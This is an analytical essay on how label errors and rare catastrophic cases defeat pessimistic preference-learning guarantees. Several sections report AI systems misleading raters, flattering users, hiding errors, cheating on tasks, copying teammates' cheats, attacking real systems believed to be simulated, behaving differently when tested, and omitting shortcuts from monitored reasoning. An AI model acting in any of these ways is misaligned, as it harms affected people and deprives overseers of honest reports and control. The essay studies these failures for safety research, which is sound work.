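Uncertainty therefore raises a response's effective reward in one treatment and lowers it by the same amount in the other. Suppose response a has a known reward of 1.0, response b has a mean reward of 1.2 with a standard deviation of 0.3, and β = 0.1. The correction is 0.45, so b's effective reward is 1.65 if the correction is added and 0.75 if it is subtracted. If the reference policy gives both responses equally often, the trained policy gives b 99.8% of the time in the first case and 7.6% in the second.

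The pessimistic formula also covers the common ways of combining an ensemble's scores. It approaches the average score as β grows and the lowest score as β shrinks, and for normal distributions it equals the average minus a multiple of the variance. Using the normal version for other distributions can be too cautious. If eight of ten reward models score a response at 1 and two score it at 0, the exact formula with β = 0.1 gives 0.16, while the normal approximation gives −0.09, which is lower than any of the ten scores. Hahami and colleagues, who report no experiments, still recommend the approximation for small ensembles because a few scores are not enough to estimate the distribution's shape.

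The data determine the distribution of rewards but not the sign of the correction, and Bayesian reasoning doesn't require optimism. Someone who maximises expected reward minus the KL penalty uses the mean reward with no correction, and in the example gives b 88% of the time. The plus sign appears because the derivation averages the exponential of the reward instead of the reward. The size of the correction is also a choice, since Hahami and colleagues set the adversary's penalty weight equal to the KL weight only for simplicity.

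Which sign is better depends on whether anyone can find out during training that b was a bad choice. With a fixed dataset nobody can, which favours the minus sign. If people can compare new responses as training proceeds, trying b soon reveals its quality, and the plus sign becomes more attractive.

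## When preference labels do not measure the intended reward

Suppose raters compare two answers to a hard question, one correct but hesitant and the other wrong but confident, and have no way to check either. They prefer the wrong one 60% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this gives the wrong answer a reward ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.405 higher than the correct one. The 95% interval narrows from about ±0.40 after 100 comparisons to ±0.04 after 10,000.

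Suppose the intended reward scores the correct answer one point above the wrong one, so the wrong answer's true lead is −1. Suppose also that the reference policy gives both answers equally often. A policy that maximises its smallest plausible gain then behaves as follows.

| Comparisons | Plausible lead of the wrong answer | Pessimistic policy | True gain over the reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
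| 25 | −0.39 to 1.21 | Same as the reference policy | 0 |
| 100 | 0.01 to 0.81 | Always the wrong answer | −0.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.37 to 0.45 | Always the wrong answer | −0.5 |

With 25 comparisons, the raters' preference could still be due to chance, so a pessimistic method leaves the model unchanged. More data remove that doubt but make the model worse, because the set of plausible rewards shrinks around the wrong value. A theorem like the one for χPO still holds, because its r* is whatever score produced the labels, and the policy does well on that score. But the developer wanted a different reward, which lies outside the set, so the first step of the pessimism proof does not apply to it.

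Labels can differ from the intended reward for two reasons. First, the preference model may be wrong because no single score per response explains people's choices. This can show up in the data, for example as circular preferences. Second, the raters may all err in the same direction. The 60:40 labels fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly, so no test of fit would reveal this error.

### Mixed raters and hidden context

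A reward model takes a prompt and a response as input, but people's choices also depend on who they are and what they were asked to judge. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call this missing information *hidden context* in *Distributional Preference Learning*. In their example, most students who use a college admissions chatbot come from well-off families. These students would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students, so training on user preferences makes the chatbot leave it out.

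More labels cannot fix this. Suppose 80% of users lose 0.1 points from reading about the grant and the other 20%, the poorer students, gain 5. Mentioning the grant raises the average benefit by 0.92 points, but 80% of the labels favor leaving it out, so the Bradley–Terry fit scores the response that mentions it 1.39 points lower. Now suppose the poorer students gain only 0.1. Mentioning the grant then lowers the average benefit by 0.06 points, so leaving it out is right. The labels are identical in both cases, because each one records which response a person preferred but not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic algorithm can always rank responses by their average benefit from such comparisons, even with unlimited data.

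They also show that if raters compare every pair equally often, the fitted reward ranks responses by their *Borda count*, the average probability of beating another response. Borda count is an old voting rule in which a third option can change the order of the other two. Suppose 55 of 100 raters rank three responses a, b, c, another 40 rank them b, c, a, and the last 5 rank them c, a, b. Sixty raters prefer a to b, so the reward model would put a first if the data contained only those two responses. With c included, b wins 67.5% of its comparisons and a wins 57.5%, so the reward model puts b first.

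Raters can exploit the rule too. If the 55 raters whose favorite is a falsely rank b last, b's share falls to 40% and a ranks first.

As a partial remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues train a reward model to predict a distribution of scores for each response instead of one number. They tested it on an Anthropic dataset in which half the comparisons reward helpfulness and half reward harmlessness, without labels showing which is which. Each test pair contained a safe response and a "jailbroken" one, which complies with a harmful request because of a trick in the prompt. An ordinary reward model scored the jailbroken response higher in 3.7% of pairs after training on the harmlessness data and in 25.1% after training on both halves. For one distributional model, also trained on both halves, the figure was 32.1%. When they scored each response by the 1st percentile of its distribution, this fell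 to 13.4%, and accuracy at judging helpfulness stayed at 66.2%.

Scoring by a low percentile penalizes disagreement rather than scarce data, so the penalty does not vanish as comparisons accumulate. Like an ensemble of reward models, it does not protect against shared mistakes.

### LatentCP-DPO

Most theorems for pessimistic methods simply assume that the preference model is correct. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LatentCP-DPO*, calculate how quickly their uncertainty set loses its guarantee when the model is wrong. They build the set with *conformal prediction*, a technique that uses held-out data to decide how many possible outcomes a prediction must include. For pairwise comparisons it works as follows:

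1. Train an ordinary DPO policy on part of the labelled comparisons. This is the pilot policy.
2. On a separate calibration set, compute how improbable each label is under the pilot policy. Choose a threshold that a share 1 − γ of the labels do not exceed.
3. For a new pair of responses, keep every label that does not exceed the threshold. This prediction set may contain one label, both or neither.
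4. Form the uncertainty set from all reward differences under which the Bradley–Terry model gives the prediction set a probability of at least 1 − γ/α. If no reward difference qualifies, allow all of them.
5. Train the final policy on unlabelled pairs, maximising the expected log-likelihood under the least favourable reward difference in each set.

If new comparisons resemble the calibration data, a person's label falls outside the prediction set with probability at most γ. Let R be the probability of a label outside the prediction set under the true reward difference. If the Bradley–Terry model is correct, R is at most γ on average. The true reward difference can be missing from the uncertainty set only if R exceeds γ/α. By Markov's inequality, this happens with probability at most γ ÷ (γ/α) = α.

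Now let the model be wrong, and let Δ be the average gap between people's actual choice probabilities and those that the Bradley–Terry model gives for the true rewards. R can then average up to γ + Δ, and the same argument gives

probability that the set misses the truth ≤ α(1 + Δ/γ)

With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, a Δ of 0.05 doubles the bound on the failure rate from 10% to 20%. At Δ = 0.45, the bound reaches 100%, so it no longer guarantees anything.

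The bound also equals α + Δ/ε, where ε = γ/α, and the same ε limits how much the policy learns. When the prediction set contains a single label, the worst-case loss has the form that Jian and Yang derived for flipped labels, with ε as the assumed error rate. The implicit reward difference therefore stops growing at log((1 − ε)/ε). If ε is ½ or more, as with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, the difference stays at zero and the policy learns no preference. To learn anything from pairs, the developer must choose an ε below ½, and every percentage point of Δ then adds more than two points to the failure bound. In a test on human comparisons, Liu, Xu and colleagues used α = 0.3 and γ = 0.04, which lets the policy reach 87% confidence in a preference, but the bound reaches 1 and guarantees nothing once Δ reaches 0.093.

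The bound is also an average over pairs. In the 60:40 example, the intended reward implies that people should choose the correct answer 73% of the time, but they choose it 40% of the time, a gap of 0.33. If one pair in ten is like this and the model is correct for the rest, Δ is 0.033. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, the set may then miss the truth for 17% of pairs, which could include every pair on which raters are wrong. Nobody can compute Δ for a real dataset, because it depends on the true rewards.

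A further theorem bounds how far the trained policy falls short of the best one in reward minus the KL penalty. That theorem assumes that Δ is zero. Even then, the method has a bias that more unlabelled pairs do not remove. Suppose people prefer response a 95% of the time, the prediction set contains only that label, and ε is ⅓. With β = 1 and a reference policy that gives both responses equally often, the ideal policy gives a 95% of the time, while LatentCP-DPO stops at 67%. The paper proves that with α, γ and the calibration set fixed, some problems leave a loss of at least a constant times

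(1 − 2ε)² · (γ + 1/n_cal)

however many unlabelled pairs the developer adds, where n_cal is the number of calibration comparisons. The bias can be small. In one simulation the loss fell from 0.00057 with 128 unlabelled pairs to 0.000027 with about a million, just above its floor.

Mild errors in the preference model did little harm in the paper's tests. Liu, Xu and colleagues assigned known rewards to real responses, six per prompt, and generated rankings of them. They then swapped two neighbouring responses in 10% of the rankings. The uncertainty set still contained the true rewards 98% of the time, far above the 70% that the theorem guarantees without swaps. The policy's loss rose by 7.5%. But the swaps were random, and the tests did not include consistent biases, such as raters preferring confident answers, which would shift many rankings the same way.

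### Preferences that no score can represent

Pooling raters who have different preferences can also produce cyclic preferences. Suppose a third of raters rank three responses a > b > c, another third rank them b > c > a, and the rest rank them c > a > b. Then a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a, each with probability two-thirds. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three responses the same score and predicts 50% for every pair.

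One can drop scores and look for a *minimax winner*, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time, but this makes the guarantee harder to obtain. The paper that introduced χPO proves that data covering a minimax winner well are not enough, in general, for any algorithm to find an approximate one. It describes two problems that differ only in people's preferences, each with a minimax winner whose coverage coefficient is at most 2. For any algorithm and any number of comparisons, on at least one of these problems another policy beats the algorithm's policy at least 53% of the time on average.

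To see why, suppose people have compared a and b, which tie and make up half the data each, but have never seen c. In one possible world, a beats c 70% of the time and c always beats b, so the right policy is always to answer a. In another, a and b are swapped, so the right policy is always to answer b. The data are the same in both worlds. The safest policy answers a and b two-sevenths of the time each and c the rest, and in either world some rival still beats it 59% of the time. Learning without a reward requires information about how the policy would fare against every possible rival, including rivals absent from the data, whereas with a reward it is enough to know how good the comparator is.

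P3O, the pessimistic method of Gupta and colleagues, avoids the problem by considering only rival policies that the data cover. The guarantee for an iterative version of χPO instead requires that, whatever policy training produces, the data cover some rival that beats it nearly as well as the best rival would.

*Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) adds uncertainty about the preferences themselves. It starts from a table of estimated probabilities that each response beats every other response. An adversary chooses a rival policy and a new table, but the KL divergences between the new and old probabilities, summed over all pairs, cannot exceed a budget ρ. If the true table is within this budget, the policy's worst-case win rate, leaving aside the KL penalty, is at least the value of this game.

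Training with this budget protects against "fragile consensus". An adversary needs a budget of only about 0.002 to turn a 53:47 preference into a tie, but 0.22 to do the same to an 80:20 preference. The robust policy therefore relies less on narrow majorities. In tests on 60 small artificial games, each with one narrow and two wide margins, it had a better worst-case value than the non-robust method on every game when the test budget matched the training budget. But a policy trained with a budget of 0.4 did worse on average than the non-robust one when the test budget was 0.1 or less.

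A shared budget suits errors in a few pairs, but misled raters cause errors in many pairs at once. Moving one pair from a 60:40 preference for the wrong answer to the intended 73:27 preference for the correct one takes 0.225 from the budget. If four of eight responses are correct and raters make the same mistake about all 16 pairs of one correct and one incorrect response, the true table is 3.6 away from the estimated one. That is nine times the largest budget used for training in the artificial games.

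The method did better on mixed raters. In a test on film reviews, Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues simulated three groups of annotators with different tastes and varied each group's share of the population. The robust policy beat the non-robust one under at least 76.6% of the resulting preferences at every setting in the main comparison. On summarisation, three language models not used in training chose the robust policy's summaries in 58% to 73% of cases in five of six comparisons, and the sixth was a tie. The paper states that none of its experiments verifies the guarantees, which cover only finite lists of responses.

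The summarisation test also gives a rough idea of how large Δ might be. For the AI judge that supplied the training preferences, the best Bradley–Terry fit was wrong by 3.1 percentage points on average, and 1.4% of triples were circular. If human choices were equally far from the Bradley–Terry model, LatentCP-DPO's failure bound would rise from 30% to 53% at the settings used for human comparisons.

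### Raters misled by the model they are judging

Raters' mistakes can also become more common as training proceeds, because training rewards errors that raters fail to notice. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested this on tasks with known answers. For question answering, 35 people recruited online had three minutes to decide which of two answers was correct. They saw the model's choice, its argument and a passage of about 5,000 tokens. For programming, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct and could run their own tests. The evaluators judged outputs from before and after reinforcement learning, using 250 questions per task.

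| Task and training reward | Change in approval (points) | Wrong outputs accepted before (%) | Wrong outputs accepted after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 | 46.7 | 70.2 |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 41.0 | 65.1 |
| Programs, passing two simple tests | +14.3 | 29.6 | 47.9 |

The outputs were hardly more correct after training. The evaluators remained careful. They used the full three minutes on questions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's. When answering questions, the trained models gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. Models trained on exact correctness misled people far less often.

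For a time this was the main evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead, but it has not held up well. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reported major bugs in the code that made the training setup unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. The figures in the table may therefore come from people judging models that had exploited a broken reward, which would make them weak evidence of how often normal training produces such models. In the LessWrong version of the critique, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll still accept that optimising for human feedback gives a model an incentive to mislead.

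### Raters who see only part of the work

Careful raters make consistent errors too if the evidence is hidden from them. When a model carries out a long task, for example, a rater may see only a log or a final report. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyses this case mathematically. Let J(π) be the true average value of a policy and J_obs(π) the value that raters infer from what they see. Then

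J_obs(π) = J(π) + E⁺(π) − E⁻(π)

where E⁺ is the average amount by which raters overestimate the policy's work and E⁻ the average amount by which they underestimate it. Training on the raters' labels maximises J_obs, even with unlimited data.

Suppose the policy that maximises J_obs is not truly optimal, and the truly optimal policy does not maximise J_obs. The first policy then has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the second. By the formula, it must have a larger E⁺, a smaller E⁻ or both, so at least one of two failures must occur. One is what the paper calls *deceptive inflation*, a rise in both overestimation and J_obs. The other is what it calls *overjustification*, a fall in both underestimation and true value, because the model puts effort into looking good that it should have put into the task.

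Consider three ways in which an agent might install software for a rater who reads only the log:

| Behaviour | True value | Raters' estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Works efficiently, writes a short log | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Works more slowly, documents every step | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Hides error messages | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The first behaviour is best, but training on labels favours the third. A rule against hiding errors would shift training to the second, which is overjustification. Replacing the reward model with a direct method makes no difference, since the paper shows that the same problem affects Inverse Preference Learning, which, like DPO, trains without a separate reward model.

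Raters with perfect judgement would give the same labels in this example, so hiring more careful raters would not help. Raters need to see more of what the agent did.

### Flattery and persuasion

People sometimes prefer an answer that pleases them even when they could check whether it is correct. Researchers call a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear *sycophancy*. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. By OpenAI's account, the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy. A trial with a small share of users had looked good before release, as one would expect if the trial and the training both relied on what users liked in the moment.

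*Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured satisfaction and honesty separately. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top rating for satisfaction, a 48% increase. On a benchmark about selling products, all four kinds of misleading language that the paper tracks also became more common: empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and *paltering* (using true statements to create a false impression). RLHF would have looked like an unambiguous improvement under an uncertainty set built from the satisfaction ratings.

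More recent experiments look at which tactics work on people. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people and language models tried to persuade others to choose an answer, sometimes a false one. In one of its analyses, flattery was the only tactic that predicted success, with an odds ratio of 2.49. For a persuader who would otherwise succeed half the time, that corresponds to a 71% success rate. The result is a correlation, since persuaders chose their own tactics. The language models flattered more and made fewer false statements than the human persuaders did.

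Training a model to persuade can also damage its ability to recognise falsehoods. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) describes a model trained to convince a receiver about cases with a fixed body of evidence. At several points in training, the researchers asked the model whether claims it had fabricated were true. Its error rate on the same claims rose during training, and was higher when it was asked in its persuasive role than when it was asked the question on its own. A fabricated claim is therefore not always a deliberate lie, and asking the model to check itself becomes less useful the longer it trains.

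User feedback can reward a model for manipulating a few users, even if it leaves the rest unaffected. Preference training raises the reward on each prompt separately, so the model can learn to flatter only users whose messages suggest they will reward flattery, and a test on typical users would miss this behavior.

Persuasion can also change the preferences that r* is meant to represent. Suppose a user prefers a cautious investment plan to a risky one by 0.2 points, but after a long conversation with the model prefers the risky one by a full point. A label collected after the conversation records the second preference. The theorems treat r* as a fixed function of the prompt and response, so their guarantees do not distinguish a model that satisfied the user's preferences from one that changed them. The developer has to decide whether to count the user's earlier view, their later view or the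 view they would hold if better informed, and then collect labels that measure it.

### Getting the intended reward back into the set

Developers can improve their labels by hiring better raters, helping raters check responses, or collecting new comparisons as the model changes. Any of these can bring the intended reward back inside the uncertainty set, but each has its own requirements.

Suppose expert raters choose the correct answer in the opening example 90% of the time, while ordinary raters choose it 40% of the time. If the two groups' labels are combined, experts must supply a fifth of them for the correct answer to be chosen half the time, and two-thirds to reach the 73% that the intended reward implies. A few expert labels are more useful for checking the other labels, provided that the developer records who gave each one. About 100 comparisons with independently verified answers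 would be enough to show that ordinary raters favour the wrong answer. Someone still has to verify the answers, and the comparisons must include the kinds of responses that raters misjudge.

Helping raters check answers can make their judgments worse. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) measured *false trust*, the share of wrong answers among those that users judged correct. Showing people a model's reasoning or its explanation of an answer made them accept more answers. False trust was very high when the explanation gave only the answer's merits, and lowest when it gave both merits and faults. So an assistant that helps raters should argue against an answer as well as for it.

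Checking facts one at a time looks promising too. In the persuasion experiments of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, persuaders misled people without making any false statement in only 51 of 3,563 conversations. A reliable fact-checker would therefore have found a false statement in nearly every misleading conversation. That might change if developers trained models against the fact-checker, since misleading statements would then earn more reward than false ones. Misleading statements are also harder to check for, because the judges in the study agreed less about what was misleading than about any other category.

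Fresh comparisons mainly solve the problem of poor coverage. They show what raters think of the current policy's responses, but raters who misjudge those responses will also mislabel the new pairs. Raters' accuracy can also change during training. In the question-answering experiment by Wen and colleagues, the error rate was much higher on the trained model than on the original, whatever the cause, so measuring it only on the original would have badly understated it. Each new round of labels therefore needs its own sample of verified answers.

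If verification is impossible, a developer can widen the set by a fixed amount that does not shrink with more data. In the 60:40 example with 10,000 comparisons, an allowance of 0.37 points for rater bias brings zero back into the interval, so the pessimistic policy stays with the reference. Including the intended reward would require an allowance of 1.37 points. Even the smaller allowance stops the model from learning any preference that fewer than about 59% of raters share, including correct ones. The developer has to base the size of the allowance on knowledge about the raters, because the labels contain no information about it.

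## Failures that an average reward over prompts cannot show

Even if raters made no mistakes and the uncertainty set contained the intended reward, the theorems would bound only J, the average reward over prompts like those in the training data, so a policy could meet the bound and still fail badly.

### What a small average gap permits

Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1, and a theorem guarantees that a policy's average reward is at most 0.01 below that of an excellent comparator. A policy meets this bound if it matches the comparator on 99% of prompts and gives the worst possible answer on the other 1%. If a service handles a billion prompts a day, that policy would give the worst possible answer to ten million of them.

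Good answers on some prompts can also offset bad answers on others. The same bound allows the policy to fail totally on 5.7% of prompts if it beats the comparator by 0.05 on each of the rest.

Adding data shrinks the guaranteed gap slowly. With a narrow range of rewards, the χPO formula requires 4.2 million comparisons to guarantee a gap of 0.1. Limiting total failures to one prompt in a million requires a gap of 10⁻⁶, even without any offsets, which raises the requirement to 4.2 × 10¹⁶ comparisons.

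The accuracy of a reward model is an average too. Suppose the best response to a prompt has a true reward of 1, and the reference policy gives a response b, with a true reward of 0, one time in a thousand. A learned reward that scores b at 1.1 and everything else correctly has an average error of only 0.0011 on the reference policy's responses. The policy that maximises this learned reward always answers b, so its true reward is 0. A low average error therefore rules out such a loss only if the error is smaller than the reference policy's probability of giving each bad response. A language model has so many possible responses that the probability of some bad ones is lower than any average error a developer could hope to reach. Developers usually protect against this by penalising the policy for moving away from the reference policy.

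### Rare, enormous errors in the learned reward

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the KL penalty can fail completely as a protection. The paper treats the learned reward as the true reward plus an error, and its result depends on how quickly large errors become rare. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. If the learned reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, there are policies with arbitrarily high learned reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy. If the true reward is not also heavy-tailed, these policies achieve no higher true reward than the reference policy.

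The proof constructs such a policy by choosing a threshold t and raising the total probability of responses with a learned reward above t to c/t, for some constant c. In the following example, c = 10 and the error exceeds x with probability x⁻³.

| Threshold t | How often the policy exceeds it | Gain in learned reward | KL divergence | Coverage coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 15 | 0.15 | 100,000 |
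| 100,000 | 0.01% | 15 | 0.0024 | 10 million |
| 10 million | 0.0001% | 15 | 0.000034 | 1 billion |

The policy answers as before at least 99% of the time, so its true reward hardly changes. If the error were normally distributed with the same variance, a gain of 15 would require a KL divergence of at least 150.

Kwa and colleagues leave open whether another penalty would do better. The last column suggests that the chi-squared penalty in χPO would, at least in this example. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, any policy that gains 15 from this error has a coverage coefficient above 300, so with β = 0.1 the penalty is at least 30, twice the gain. This works only if the error has finite variance. If the probability that the error exceeds x falls like x^(−1.5), the construction's coefficient shrinks towards 1 as t grows, and the chi-squared penalty fails too.

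Real reward models may not have such heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues used Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model, and the scores were roughly normally distributed. Scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens were harder to classify. They also searched for token sequences with very high rewards. A policy that produced the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 and a learned reward only about 0.02 higher. But they couldn't search the whole space, and they expect that future sources of reward may have heavier tails. Even if errors are heavy-tailed, training may not find the harmful policies, because they are only one family among those that score well.

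Light-tailed error does not guarantee a good result either. If the error is also independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit. Gao and colleagues instead observed that the gold score peaked and then fell. Kwa and colleagues think this happened because the error depends on the true reward.

The paper gives an example in which the true reward has a standard normal distribution. The learned reward's error is zero except for mediocre responses, those with a true reward between −1 and 1, where it is normal with a standard deviation of 2. If we keep only responses whose learned reward exceeds a high threshold, nearly all of them are mediocre, because large errors are much more common than outstanding responses. As the threshold rises, the average true reward of the kept responses stops growing and approaches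 a limit, which is 0 according to the paper but 1 by direct calculation.

### Capped rewards

A bounded reward rules out the heavy-tailed failure, and the pessimistic theorems assume that the reward is bounded. But real losses can exceed any convenient bound. Kwa and colleagues mention a stock-trading agent, which would ignore huge gains and losses if its developer clipped its rewards. Suppose one strategy earns 1 on 99% of days and loses 1,000 on the rest, and another earns 0.5 every day. Their true averages are −9.01 and 0.5. With rewards clipped to between −1 and 1, the averages become 0.98 and 0.5, so training favours the strategy that loses money on average.

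Raising the cap requires many more labels if the rewards come from comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people choose a response that trails by 10 points about once in 22,000 times, and one that trails by 20 points about once in 485 million times. A developer would need hundreds of millions of labels for a single pair to learn that one bad answer is far worse than the other. Shrinking the scale doesn't help either. If a catastrophe is as bad as a thousand ordinary failures and lowers the reward by 1, an ordinary failure lowers it by 0.001, and a policy that has an ordinary failure on every prompt still meets a bound of 0.01.

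Reported incidents vary widely in severity. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 user reports of misbehaving AI agents. The reports are unverified, and a language model rated 40.7% of them negligible, 38.1% minor, 17.1% significant and 3.4% severe. Suppose a minor incident does 1 unit of harm, a significant one 10 and a severe one 1,000. Severe incidents then account for 94% of the total harm. If a capped reward instead counts each minor, significant or severe incident as one failure, severe incidents account for 6% of the failures.

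Each failure can also become more harmful while the failure rate stays the same. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has warned that cheating could do more damage as models become more capable, even if they cheat no more often.

### Agents that cheat on tasks

An agent is a language model that acts through tools, for instance by editing files or running programs. The security startup Gray Swan tests how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rates include 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. The highest was 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash, as Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic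 Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared cache, deleted a large file that another team was still using.

These rates are also averages. A model with a rate of 8.0% might cheat in 8% of runs in every scenario, or in every run of two of the 25 scenarios and never in the rest. A customer whose work resembled those two scenarios would find the model useless.

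AISI found that models cheated in its cybersecurity tests without being prompted to. It counts a run as cheating if the model goes outside the task's scope or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. An automated monitor looks for these runs and can miss some, so its rates are lower bounds.

None of this tests the theorems, which concern particular training methods, but it does show what a guarantee for agents would have to cover. In the theorems, a rater compares two texts. To fit an agent into this setup, one can treat its whole run as one long text and include its effects on files and other people's work in the reward. Cheating is then an ordinary reward error, in which the learned reward overrates runs that only appear to succeed. An uncertainty set could include this error.

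The drawback is that the bound loosens as the coverage coefficient grows. If a comparator makes each of 50 steps 20% more likely than the reference policy does, its coefficient is about 9,100. Raters would also have to notice the deleted file.

### Cheating that spreads

Treating the run as one text fails when agents work together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. In one experiment, agents could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. The cheating rate was 33% when the record was empty and 94% when it showed a teammate's accepted cheat. Most agents copied the cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. The effect carried over when agents moved on to a new problem with no submissions to copy. The cheating rate there was 70% among agents who had previously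 seen an accepted cheat and 32% among those whose earlier record had been empty.

The theorems assume that prompts are independent draws from a fixed distribution. When one agent's response becomes part of another agent's prompt, the distribution depends on the policy. This creates feedback that is absent from ordinary preference training and can make control loops unstable.

In networks of 256 agents, Vaid found that 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. As a rough calculation, suppose exposure explains the whole difference. If two other agents see each submission, one cheat leads to 0.84 more on average, and cheating dies out. If three see it, the average is 1.26, and cheating spreads through the network. A bound on how often an isolated agent cheats is the same in both cases.

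### Real systems mistaken for simulations

In July 2026 AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on a challenge to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, as was then its standard practice. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs.

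Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the evaluation in simulation. The model often gave invalid reasons for thinking its targets were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly.

A reward r*(x, a) assigns one score to each pair of prompt x and response a. But the same attack commands, in reply to the same prompt, are harmless on a simulated network and harmful on a real one. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 such prompts come from simulations, where an attack scores 1, and one comes from a real network, where it scores 0. The attack's average score is 0.999, so a policy that always attacks is almost optimal, and collecting more labels would not change this.

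That explains only part of what Mythos 5 did. Its justifications were invalid, so it could have drawn a better conclusion from the evidence it had, and labels can penalise that kind of bad reasoning. But no reward over prompts and responses can express the part of the failure that depends on facts missing from the prompt.

Such cases can also be extremely rare. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four others, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet. A first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the incidents, or one per 47,000 transcripts. A later search of about 481 million transcripts, most of them from other kinds of work, found all four and nothing else as severe,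 or one per 120 million. The average depended on which other transcripts Anthropic counted, although the harm was the same. The second search may have missed some incidents, because it used Claude to review only the 9.2 million transcripts that a simpler filter had flagged.

### Behaviour during tests

A model that can recognise a test may behave differently in use, yet developers collect labels and run safety tests before release and assume that its behaviour will stay the same. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a forum post, examines Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of that model's audit transcripts, signals inside the model linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. The post distinguishes this awareness from *evaluation invariance*, which means behaving the same way whether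 or not one expects to be tested, and which an aware model can still have. But according to cheema, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how awareness changes the model's behaviour.

An audit could understate misbehaviour by a modest or a large amount, depending on how many of the tests the model recognises. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and an audit finds misbehaviour in 1% of runs. If the model recognises 43% of the tests, it misbehaves in 1.8% of the others. If it recognises 95%, it misbehaves in 20% of the others. The rate in unrecognised tests would also be its rate in real use if nothing there looked like a test.

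A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also make its behaviour worse. This seems to have happened when Mythos 5 attacked real people while reasoning that they were part of a test.

Formally, this is a difference between the prompts that people labelled and the prompts that users send. A set of prompt distributions could include this difference, as in the DRO methods for shifted prompts. But those methods rely on the model behaving similarly on similar prompts. A model that reacts to a small sign that it is being tested can behave very differently on two prompts that any measure of distance puts close together.

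Checking the model's written reasoning is one way to notice this. OpenAI has published examples of models reasoning about hidden tests and about whether anyone could see that they had broken an instruction. But AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) finds that several properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening in pre-release tests.

### Reasoning that leaves out the shortcut

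Training could weaken them further. If a grader reads a model's written reasoning and penalises any shortcut described there, the model can avoid the penalty by taking the shortcut without mentioning it.

At least two developers have run this risk by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error at Anthropic that exposed about 8% of the written reasoning to the reward function and affected three models before anyone noticed. At OpenAI, automated graders could read the reasoning during part of the training of some recent models. OpenAI examined whether this had made its models harder to monitor and reported reassuring evidence that it had not. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis.

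These accidents are failures of the training procedure, which no uncertainty set of rewards covers. But even when training runs as designed, a bound on J does not show whether a model reports its shortcuts. Suppose two policies each take a shortcut in 10% of runs, and policy A always mentions it while policy B never does. Their runs without shortcuts can be identical word for word, but a reader can trust a run that mentions no shortcut only if it came from policy A. If it came from policy B, there is still a 10% chance that it contains one.

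J scores each response separately and averages the scores, so it gives those identical runs the same value. What a reader can infer from a run that mentions no shortcut, however, depends on what the policy writes in other runs. A grader could give policy B's shortcuts a low score only if it could detect them without the reasoning, and then nobody would need the reasoning to find them.

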